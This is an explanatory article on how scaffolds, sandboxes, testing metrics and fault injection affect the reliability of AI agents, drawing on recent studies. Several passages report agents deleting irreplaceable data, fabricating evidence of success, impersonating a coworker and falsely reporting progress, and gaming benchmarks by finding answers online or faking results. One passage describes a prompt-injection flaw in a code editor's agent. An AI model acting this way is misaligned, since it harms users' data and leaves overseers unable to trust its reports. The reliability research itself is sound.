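# How scaffolding, sandboxing and task decomposition affect the reliability of agentic AI deployments

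## What an agent is made of, and why it needs more around it than a chatbot

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking an action, checking the result and using it to choose the next action. At its centre is a large language model, the same kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot. Organisations use agents to repair software, process documents and answer customers. An agent may finish a job one day and fail at it the next. This is partly because of the model, which most organisations that run agents cannot change. Much of the rest comes from the software around the model, the limits on what it can reach, and how the organisations divide the job into steps, all of which they can change.

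### The parts and their names

A *model* receives text, called its *context*, and returns more text. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out that to be part of an agent, a model needs at least a memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools that act on something. The *scaffold* is the software that supplies these. It prepares the model's input, runs its tools, keeps its records and stops it. An *agent* is a model and a scaffold running together in a loop, and its *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including every input, output, action and result.

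Responsibility for how an agent behaves is shared between the *developer*, who trained the model, and the *operator*, who sets the agent up and runs it. These are often different organisations. The operator controls the *deployment*, meaning the scaffold, the instructions, the permissions, the monitoring and the *sandbox*.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, networks, credentials and computing resources an agent can reach. An instruction to stay out of a folder is only text in the model's context, so the model may still produce a command that opens the folder. A sandbox blocks that command. Gertler and colleagues distinguish sandboxes from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside the boundary without asking. The two can fail separately. An agent can delete everything in its workspace without leaving the sandbox, and approval rules cannot stop a process that has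 already escaped.

Papers use "scaffold" and "harness" inconsistently, which matters when comparing their results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the two words as synonyms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for additional software that gives the model tools, memory or help with planning. Gertler and colleagues describe a third usage, in which the scaffold is whatever exists before the run starts, such as instructions and tool definitions, and the harness executes it. They drop that distinction because a running agent keeps reassembling its instructions and tool lists, and they call the whole layer the harness. Here, "scaffold" means the whole layer.

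### Once round the loop

Suppose an automated test in a code repository fails because an invoice total is one cent too low, and the operator tells an agent to fix the code without changing the test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six responsibilities, and even this small job requires all six.

The scaffold first runs the tests and captures the terminal output, which may be thousands of lines long. It cuts this down to the name of the failing test, the error message and a few lines around it. The model can't see anything the scaffold cuts, so a clue on line 900 may be lost before the model starts work.

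Next it assembles the context: the operator's instruction, a list of available tools, the trimmed test output, the source file that the error message points to, and any notes from earlier steps. The part of the scaffold that controls the loop then calls the model. The model might reply with a sentence or two of reasoning, followed by a request, in a fixed format, to replace a line that rounds each invoice item with one that rounds only the sum.

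At this point the repository has not changed. The reply is a proposal that the scaffold has to carry out. The scaffold parses the request, confirms that the file exists and writes the new line to disk. Then it records the change, logs the step and perhaps stores a checkpoint to return to.

The scaffold applies limits throughout the loop. Before the edit, it can check whether the file is on a list of files the agent may change. If the test file is not on the list, the operator no longer has to rely on the model to follow the instruction to leave it alone. After the edit, the scaffold checks how many steps and how much time and money the run has used, then either stops or repeats the loop. If it continues, the second observation is the result of running the tests on the corrected code.

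A job like this might take a handful of turns, but others take far more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs, which averaged 28 steps on software repair and 33 on work in a computer terminal. Some reached 200.

### What a chatbot can do without

A chatbot also has software around it, which stores the conversation, adds the developer's instructions and perhaps filters the replies. But the user does most of what a scaffold does. The user reads each answer, decides whether to believe it and act on it, and ends the conversation when it stops being useful. An agent goes through dozens of turns without a person doing this at each one.

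The most serious difference is that an agent's output takes effect before anyone reads it. If a chatbot suggests deleting a directory, its user has a chance to object. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit, which relied on AI judges, flagged 65 unsafe actions across the runs, three quarters of them irreversible.

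Even harmless actions can cause problems when the scaffold cannot tell whether they worked. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, trying again may pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites one benchmark in which a simple retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, the scaffold attached a unique key to every write so that the receiving service could recognise a repeat, which cut duplicates from 28% to 4% without any change to the model.

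An agent also builds on its own mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing an error. The agent carried on as though the command had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong place. The terminal reported that the agent was not in a repository only at step 23, when it tried to save the finished work there. Each step in between was reasonable given the step before. A person following the same instructions from a chatbot might well have noticed the wrong folder name on the screen.

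An agent also carries state from step to step. Some of it goes stale, as when a colleague renames a database column and the agent's notes still hold the old name. Some of it changes meaning when the scaffold shortens earlier context to make a long run fit, a process called *compaction*. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". Ordinary data-integrity checks cannot catch this, because the stored item is intact but wrong. Chen and colleagues discuss a related finding, that compaction can erase safety rules an agent received at the start. A method tuned to keep what the task uses can drop a prohibition that has not yet come up. In the invoice example, the instruction "leave the test alone" might be gone by step 60.

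Much of the text an agent reads comes from people the operator doesn't know. Web pages, emails, bug reports and tool outputs all enter the same context as the operator's instructions, and a sentence planted in any of them can steer what the model proposes next. This is called *prompt injection*. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, when it was connected to a database service. Text submitted by outside users reached the agent through the same channel as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority over the database. A malicious page pasted into a chatbot without tools can, at worst, produce a bad answer.

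Finally, an agent needs something to end its run, whereas a chatbot stops after every reply. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer. No rule in the scaffold cut it off sooner. This kind of persistence is common. Of the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 82% continued past the last point at which they might have recovered, and in 26% the agent at some stage claimed a success and backed it with fabricated evidence. An agent's own report that it has finished is therefore a poor stopping rule.

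This extra software can also fail. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Much of the worry about long tasks comes from a simple calculation. If each of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of them succeed with probability *p*^*N*.

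| Success per step | All of 10 steps | All of 100 steps | All of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An error rate that nobody would notice in a chatbot ruins most hundred-step jobs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a task can be ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps long before the chance of success drops to a chosen level *s*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point, which looks trivial on a test of short questions, therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

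Sinha and colleagues state that this assumes every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Both assumptions are wrong in ways that matter to an operator.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate explained agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks when he measured task length by the minutes a human would need. At a constant rate, an agent with even odds on a one-hour task has a one-in-four chance on a two-hour task, and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he now argues that the risk of failing in the next minute probably falls during a task, so agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant rate predicts.

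Even that may read too much into the data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that we cannot infer how risk changes within a task from success rates across tasks of different lengths. If half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half 1%, nearly all the successes among long tasks will come from the safer half. The combined success curve then flattens as though risk were falling, although it is constant within each task. An operator therefore cannot conclude from such a curve that an agent's risk of failure falls once it has survived the first hour of a task.

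Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors are independent from one step to the next. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model's chance of having made no errors had fallen below 50%. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected.

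Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They could also complete many more steps in one turn. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, completed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that had to answer directly completed no more than six. Deleting earlier turns from the context also helped models without this training, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. What the scaffold leaves in the context can therefore change the error rate even when the model stays the same. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial, and doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

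Errors also cluster in runs on realistic tasks. In the software-repair runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. The next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These numbers probably overstate how much one error causes the next, because a hard task produces many errors whether or not one leads to another. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to most studies of this kind. The experiment with rewritten histories avoids this problem because the researchers chose where to put the errors. Together, the two studies make it hard to defend the assumption that errors are independent, but they do not establish how strongly errors depend on each other in current agents.

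**Errors that agents repair.** The second assumption, that a single mistake is fatal, is too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues compared failed and successful runs from seven 2025 models under three scaffolds, and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. If a single mistake had been fatal, about 430 of the 610 successful runs would have failed.

Rahman and colleagues found that only 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake went on to solve the task. Results varied widely with the kind of work. On software repair, the agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. On terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because little in their environment could confirm a fix. In this study, the available feedback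 mattered more than the choice of scaffold.

Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model to illustrate why repair matters so much. At each step, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. A clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without repair, about nine in ten runs are lost within 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing a contaminated run, only about four in ten are lost. Matching that result without repair would require cutting the error rate from 3% to roughly 0.6%. The figures are illustrative, not drawn from a real system, but they suggest that an operator who can't change the underlying AI model can still gain a good deal by catching errors sooner.

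The evidence needed to catch an error is often already in the trajectory. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In most of these cases, no agent acted on it. No human checked the annotations, but Zhao and colleagues report something similar using labels that humans confirmed. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, the chance to recover typically closed about one step later, and outward signs appeared around step 16.

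Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. They point to a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses did not coincide with the context filling up, so a larger context would not obviously have prevented them. An average success rate doesn't show whether a business does slightly worse every day or does well until it abruptly stops functioning, which are different problems for an operator.

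A "step" also means different things in different kinds of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so a short task still counted as short if an agent took 50 moves to do it. Across more than 3,100 runs, planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a growing share of failures as tasks got longer. The length at which agents began to fail differed widely between settings. An agent controlling a robot could handle a single movement reliably but fail completely when the job needed three in a row, while agents on websites still performed well at similar lengths. A per-step success rate from one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to another, and an operator who wants to use the formula has to start with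 runs of the job in question.

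## Setting a reliability target and measuring it

Before launch, an operator has to decide what test result would be good enough. Average success, the share of all runs that succeed, is an incomplete measure because two agents with the same average can differ in how often they succeed on every repeat of a task, how well they cope when conditions change slightly, and how much damage they do when they fail.

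The usual measure of reliability over repeated attempts is *pass^k*, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all *k* attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. By contrast, *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits an operator who can check several results and keep a good one, but an agent handling a customer's refund request usually gets only one attempt.

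### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of runs across the same ten tasks. The first is erratic, with a 90% chance of success on every task, while the second is predictable, always succeeding on nine tasks and always failing on the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Eight successes out of eight on one task | 43% | 100% on nine tasks, 0% on the tenth |
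| At least one success in eight on one task | Almost 100% | 100% on nine tasks, 0% on the tenth |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. Running each task five times would show which one the predictable agent always fails, since an erratic agent would fail a given task all five times only once in 100,000 tries. The operator can then send that task to a person and leave the other nine to the agent. Any of the erratic agent's runs might fail, so a person would have to check them all.

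The erratic agent is sometimes the better choice, though. If an automatic check can detect a bad result and a failed attempt does no harm, retrying fixes nearly all of the erratic agent's failures but none of the predictable agent's.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the operator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall 90% success rate to the eighth power gives 43% for both agents, but the predictable agent's average pass^8 is 90%. For a task with *c* successes in *N* runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of sets of *k* runs that contain only successes, or C(*c*,*k*)/C(*N*,*k*). Raising the observed rate *c*/*N* to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average.

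### Choosing the thresholds

The right reliability target depends on what happens after a failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

That reviewer has to be paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) classifies a deployment by how people actually use the approval step. If the logs show them approving everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. One way to test reviewers' attention is to insert an occasional wrong proposal, block it from taking effect, and record how often they catch it.

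Hsu and colleagues also grade actions by how easily someone can reverse them. Drafting an email is among the easiest to reverse, and sending a payment is among the hardest. They want the operator to set minimum results before the test runs, so that nobody is tempted to excuse a poor result afterward. An agent that falls below a safety minimum fails, however good its average. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their overall score, because an average can hide the catastrophic harm caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

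A target for an agent that issues refunds might require a 90% average success rate, success on all five attempts for at least 80% of tasks, a drop of no more than five percentage points when customers reword their requests, and no payment to the wrong account in any test run.

### How many runs a test needs

An agent that meets that last condition could still sometimes pay the wrong account. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with *n* successes at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives the figures for 20 and 50 runs, and the rest come from the same formula.

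| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each failure during a test increases the number of runs needed to show that a system meets its reliability target. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates a different kind of AI system but uses the same arithmetic, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The operator should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs after every failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

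Some tests won't show whether an agent meets its reliability target, so *AgentAssay* (2026) allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, the target is 85%, but after 50 trials the confidence interval extends down to 78.9%, so the operator can't yet say that the agent meets the target.

All this arithmetic assumes independent runs drawn from the work the agent will do, so repeated runs of a few tasks don't qualify. If an operator tested the predictable agent on five of its ten tasks, 20 times each, there would be an even chance that all 100 runs succeeded.

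Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average success rate into two sources. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance is (*τ*² + *q*/*N*)/*M*, where *τ*² is the variation in success between tasks and *q* is the average run-to-run variation within a task. Adding runs shrinks only the *q*/*N* term, while adding tasks shrinks the contribution from both sources. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

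Testing is also a poor way to rule out very rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. An operator who needs similar assurance against wrong payments has to get most of it from permissions and the sandbox, which can make the worst actions impossible.

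### Testing the deployment that will go live

A test result applies to the deployment that produced it. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials. If the agent can't issue refunds during the test, the test won't measure how often it would issue a wrong one. The agent therefore needs its production permissions during the test, preferably on a copy of the data. It also needs the production resource limits, since Anthropic found that removing resource limits raised an agent's score on a coding benchmark by six percentage points.

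The scaffold matters for the same reason. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of those benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold. The team built a program that started every agent through the same simple interface, ran the tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, and logged every model call and its cost. On one web-navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another, so a published score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in an operator's own scaffold. The team also found that some providers change a model without changing its name, so an operator should record the date of each test as well as the model version.

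Benchmark scores can be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 agent logs from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into a barrier such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Some agents passed without solving the task, either by finding the benchmark's answers online, which happened in eight cases, or by writing plausible results directly into their code. The team discarded the results from a scaffold distributed with τ-bench because it contained examples from the test itself. Scores also didn't reflect how serious a failure was, since an agent that declined to answer got the same zero as one that leaked a credit card number. Operators should keep the trajectory of every test run, read some of the successes as well as the failures, and separately count runs that crash before producing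 a result.

Even an accurate overall score doesn't show what made it rise or fall. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman recommend adding small tests of single behaviours, such as whether a coding agent runs the validator after editing a build file. They track the results in batches because a single run is too noisy.

### How reliable recent agents are

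Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest of these attempts to measure reliability separately from average success. They define twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web research and files, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 because those tasks contained errors.

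Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made some tool calls fail. They asked the agents to rate their own confidence and used a language model to judge rule violations and their severity.

Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The erratic agent from the earlier example would score 0.64 and the predictable one 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the average success rate.

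Average success rose steadily over two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording the instructions caused several models more trouble than tool failures did. Recent models broke rules less often, and the most common violation overall was getting an amount of money wrong.

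Agents' confidence ratings have come closer to their average success rates, but they don't reliably show which tasks will fail. On τ-bench, most models' ratings separated successful tasks from failed ones no better than chance. Operators deciding which tasks to send to a person should therefore rely on test results for each kind of task before the agent's confidence ratings.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured as models improve, because current agents are far from always succeeding and harder tasks keep arriving. They accept that an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. They used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold might change their results.

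### Making things fail on purpose

Most models in that study coped well with failing tools, but the test was mild. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls. According to their published pseudocode, the test software then retried the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing an error to the agent. At those rates, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

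Agents perform worse in harsher tests. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) tested two open-weight models, each in three scaffolds, with mostly permanent faults. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the model with six times as many parameters kept no larger share of its score. *Claw-Eval* (2026) raised the share of tool calls that returned an error or a delay from zero to 60%. The chance of at least one success in three attempts barely changed, but the chance of three successes in three dropped sharply, and an operator who looked only at the best of several attempts would have missed this drop.

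Injecting failures can also show the value of a safeguard that seems unnecessary when everything works. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an ordinary agent's success rate at activating a customer account fell from 92% with few faults to 64% with many. The success rate stayed at 100% when added software verified the tool calls.

Visible tool errors are easier to deal with than stale or corrupted values that look normal. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a run and then repeats it with a tool's response altered, which lets a developer test a fix against the identical fault. The best of the five agents tested passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using the wrong value.

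Fault-injection tests are easy to get wrong. *SSCBench* (2026) injects a fault only into tasks that the agent has already solved without one, since otherwise the agent might have failed anyway. If an agent's results vary from run to run, one success without the fault is not enough, and the operator should compare success rates over many runs with and without it. A fault may also never take effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) removed a tool that each task was supposed to need, but the fault took effect in only 71% of those trials. The paper excluded the rest; including them would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

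*Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, goes beyond broken tools to include breakdowns between agents, such as lost messages, and changes in the surrounding business, such as a late approval or a new input format. Teams most often miss the business changes, because every component still responds normally while the work comes out wrong. AWS recommends turning each failure found in production into a permanent test and blocking any release that handles those failures worse than the last one did.

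## Choosing a scaffold for the model and the task

Most operators start with an existing scaffold and configure it. Scaffolds for the same kind of work can differ greatly. Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding scaffold, gives the model a command line as its only tool and sends about 800 tokens of instructions with every step (a token is a word or part of one). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions with every step, offers separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, and compacts the conversation when it grows long. Yet *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that their success rates, averaged over four models and more than 400 software-repair tasks, differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

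*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model solved 13% of a set of tasks with one scaffold and 87% with another. To choose well, an operator needs to know how scaffolds fail and which measured differences would recur in a second test.

### How each part of a scaffold fails

A scaffold can carry out a model's request only if the model writes it in the expected format, and models differ in how well they handle each format. Zhang and colleagues searched the logs of Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for replies in which the model stated an action in its reasoning but then produced neither a tool request nor any visible text. On a set of office tasks, these replies appeared in 40.5% of runs with the Pi CLI scaffold, 6.75% of runs with Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent), and no runs with OpenCode or DeepAgents.

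The number of tools matters too. When the same team raised the number of available *skills* (files of instructions for particular kinds of work) from 200 to 900, the share of runs that delivered a usable result fell by an average of 27 percentage points with OpenCode but rose by 6 with Pi CLI. Some models need very few tools. Liu and Han report that removing either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual result on 45 hard software repairs.

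The scaffold also determines what happens when the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Mini-SWE-agent does nothing, so the run ends. This stopped 11 of 45 runs with one model, though mostly on tasks the model also failed with other scaffolds.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a remedy by running one scaffold in two configurations. In the control, the conversation grew until it filled the context window and the run stopped. The other configuration began shortening old tool results once the conversation filled half the window. It kept the newest four results in full and cut older ones to their beginning and end, with a length limit that halved each time a result's age doubled. It left the instructions alone, which avoids the risk of compaction erasing a safety rule. The table compares the two configurations on 169 software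 repairs, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model with downloadable weights.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved by the control | Solved with shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, three other models also solved more tasks in the second configuration. With the largest window, almost no run filled it and the advantage disappeared. Context handling of this kind therefore matters most to operators who run small models on their own hardware, or whose jobs fill even a large window. The second configuration also interrupted repeated failures and corrected some badly formed commands, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of context handling. Lewis ran each task only once per configuration and did not compare shortening with model-written summaries.

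A scaffold needs a rule for making retries and a limit on failed ones, because retries can rescue a run or waste a great deal of money. Models have a limit on the length of a single reply, so a long reply can break off in the middle. With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 52 of Claude Code's runs, and the scaffold prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not do this, and 34 of its runs ended on an unfinished reply, of which 33 failed. Liu and Han think this helps explain why OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with that model. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain that could still be due to chance. At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues found one pairing in which the costliest 5% of runs used 83% of all tokens, and almost all of its spending went on runs that failed.

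A scaffold can end a run before the task is solved or let it continue without progress. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks and found that each scaffold had some characteristic failures with both models. OpenHands-SDK accepted a wrong solution as finished in 14 of 100 runs, which Goose and OpenCode never did. OpenCode spent about two turns per task without changing a file or running a new command, roughly ten times as many as Goose. An operator can catch wrong solutions with an independent check and limit idle turns by ending the run after several turns without progress.

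A limit can also cut off useful work. Zhang and colleagues ran Kimi K2.7 on a set of long tasks and recorded timeouts in 120 of 300 runs with OpenCode and none with Codex CLI. Some Pi CLI runs that ended in an error had already reached the correct final state.

Finally, an agent may do the work but fail to deliver it. On tasks that required a file, MiniMax M3 with Codex CLI averaged 36 out of 100 across all runs, but about 95 in the 37% of runs that ended normally and left a file where the task had asked for it. A scaffold that checked for the file before ending the run, and sent the model back if the file was missing, might have recovered much of that difference. The check has to come early enough to leave time and money for a repair.

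### Four scaffolds with four models

Zhang and colleagues tested four scaffolds (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) with four core models on six benchmarks. The tasks included software repair, terminal work, simulated customer service, long jobs with a lot of context, office work over several simulated days, and producing files using skills. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, ran on only four benchmarks because the other two required image support. Each pairing attempted every task four times, with matched permissions and resource limits. The study produced 52,168 trajectories, including those from a harder version of one benchmark and from two systems that paired a model with its developer's own scaffold.

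The *valid completion rate* is the share of all scheduled runs that end normally and deliver a result the benchmark can score. A run that ends normally with a wrong answer counts, but one that crashes after producing a correct answer does not. The researchers report this rate alongside the task score because the scaffold with the best task score may not have the highest valid completion rate.

The next table shows average scores on two of the benchmarks. SWE-bench-45 has 45 software repairs that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour. LOCA-Bench has 75 long tasks, and the agent succeeds only if it leaves an application in exactly the right state.

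| Benchmark and model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| SWE-bench-45: MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| SWE-bench-45: Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| SWE-bench-45: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| LOCA-Bench: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.7 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 50.7 |
| LOCA-Bench: MiniMax M3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
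| LOCA-Bench: Kimi K2.7 | 8.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| LOCA-Bench: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 |

On SWE-bench-45, moving from OpenCode to Codex CLI halves MiniMax's score but slightly raises DeepSeek's. As a result, MiniMax looks far better than DeepSeek at repairing software when both use OpenCode, but worse when both use Codex CLI. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax scores four times as high with Codex CLI as with OpenCode, and it beats GPT-5.5 by 11 points when both use Codex CLI.

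Valid completion rates explain only some of the gap between scaffolds. On SWE-bench-45, 95% of MiniMax's runs with OpenCode were valid, compared with 71% with Codex CLI. But MiniMax solved the task in only 43% of its valid runs with Codex CLI, so getting every run to finish would probably not have closed the gap. On LOCA-Bench, the valid completion rates were almost the same, 97% with OpenCode and 98% with Codex CLI, but the scores were 66 points apart. The researchers point to differences in how the scaffolds select context, handle tool results and stop, but they did not test these separately.

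The office benchmark, ClawMark, shows how misleading a clean finish can be. It gives partial credit, and Kimi K2.7's results were as follows.

| Scaffold | Score out of 100 | Valid completion rate | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88% | 3.2 |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53% | 9.7 |
| Codex CLI | 12.0 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Pi CLI | 11.9 | 99% | 0.06 |

An operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have picked Codex CLI. Its low token use suggests the agent stopped after doing very little. The replies that announced an action without requesting it don't explain the low scores, since runs with such a reply scored less than 1.3 points lower than the others.

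To find out whether a pairing finishes more reliably than its parts would suggest, Zhang and colleagues calculate an *interaction residual*. If *v* is the pairing's valid completion rate averaged over the benchmarks, the residual is

*v* − (the model's average) − (the scaffold's average) + (the overall average).

MiniMax averaged 74.3% across the four scaffolds, OpenCode averaged 88.5% across the three models that ran on every benchmark, and the overall average was 79.0%. If the effects of model and scaffold were additive, MiniMax with OpenCode would reach 74.3 + 88.5 − 79.0 = 83.8%. It reached 91.7%, a residual of +7.9 points. Averaging over benchmarks can also hide large effects. Kimi with Codex CLI had a residual of −18 on SWE-bench-45 and +14 on LOCA-Bench, but almost exactly zero overall. The residual depends on which other models and scaffolds are in the comparison, so an operator can't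 apply it to a different set.

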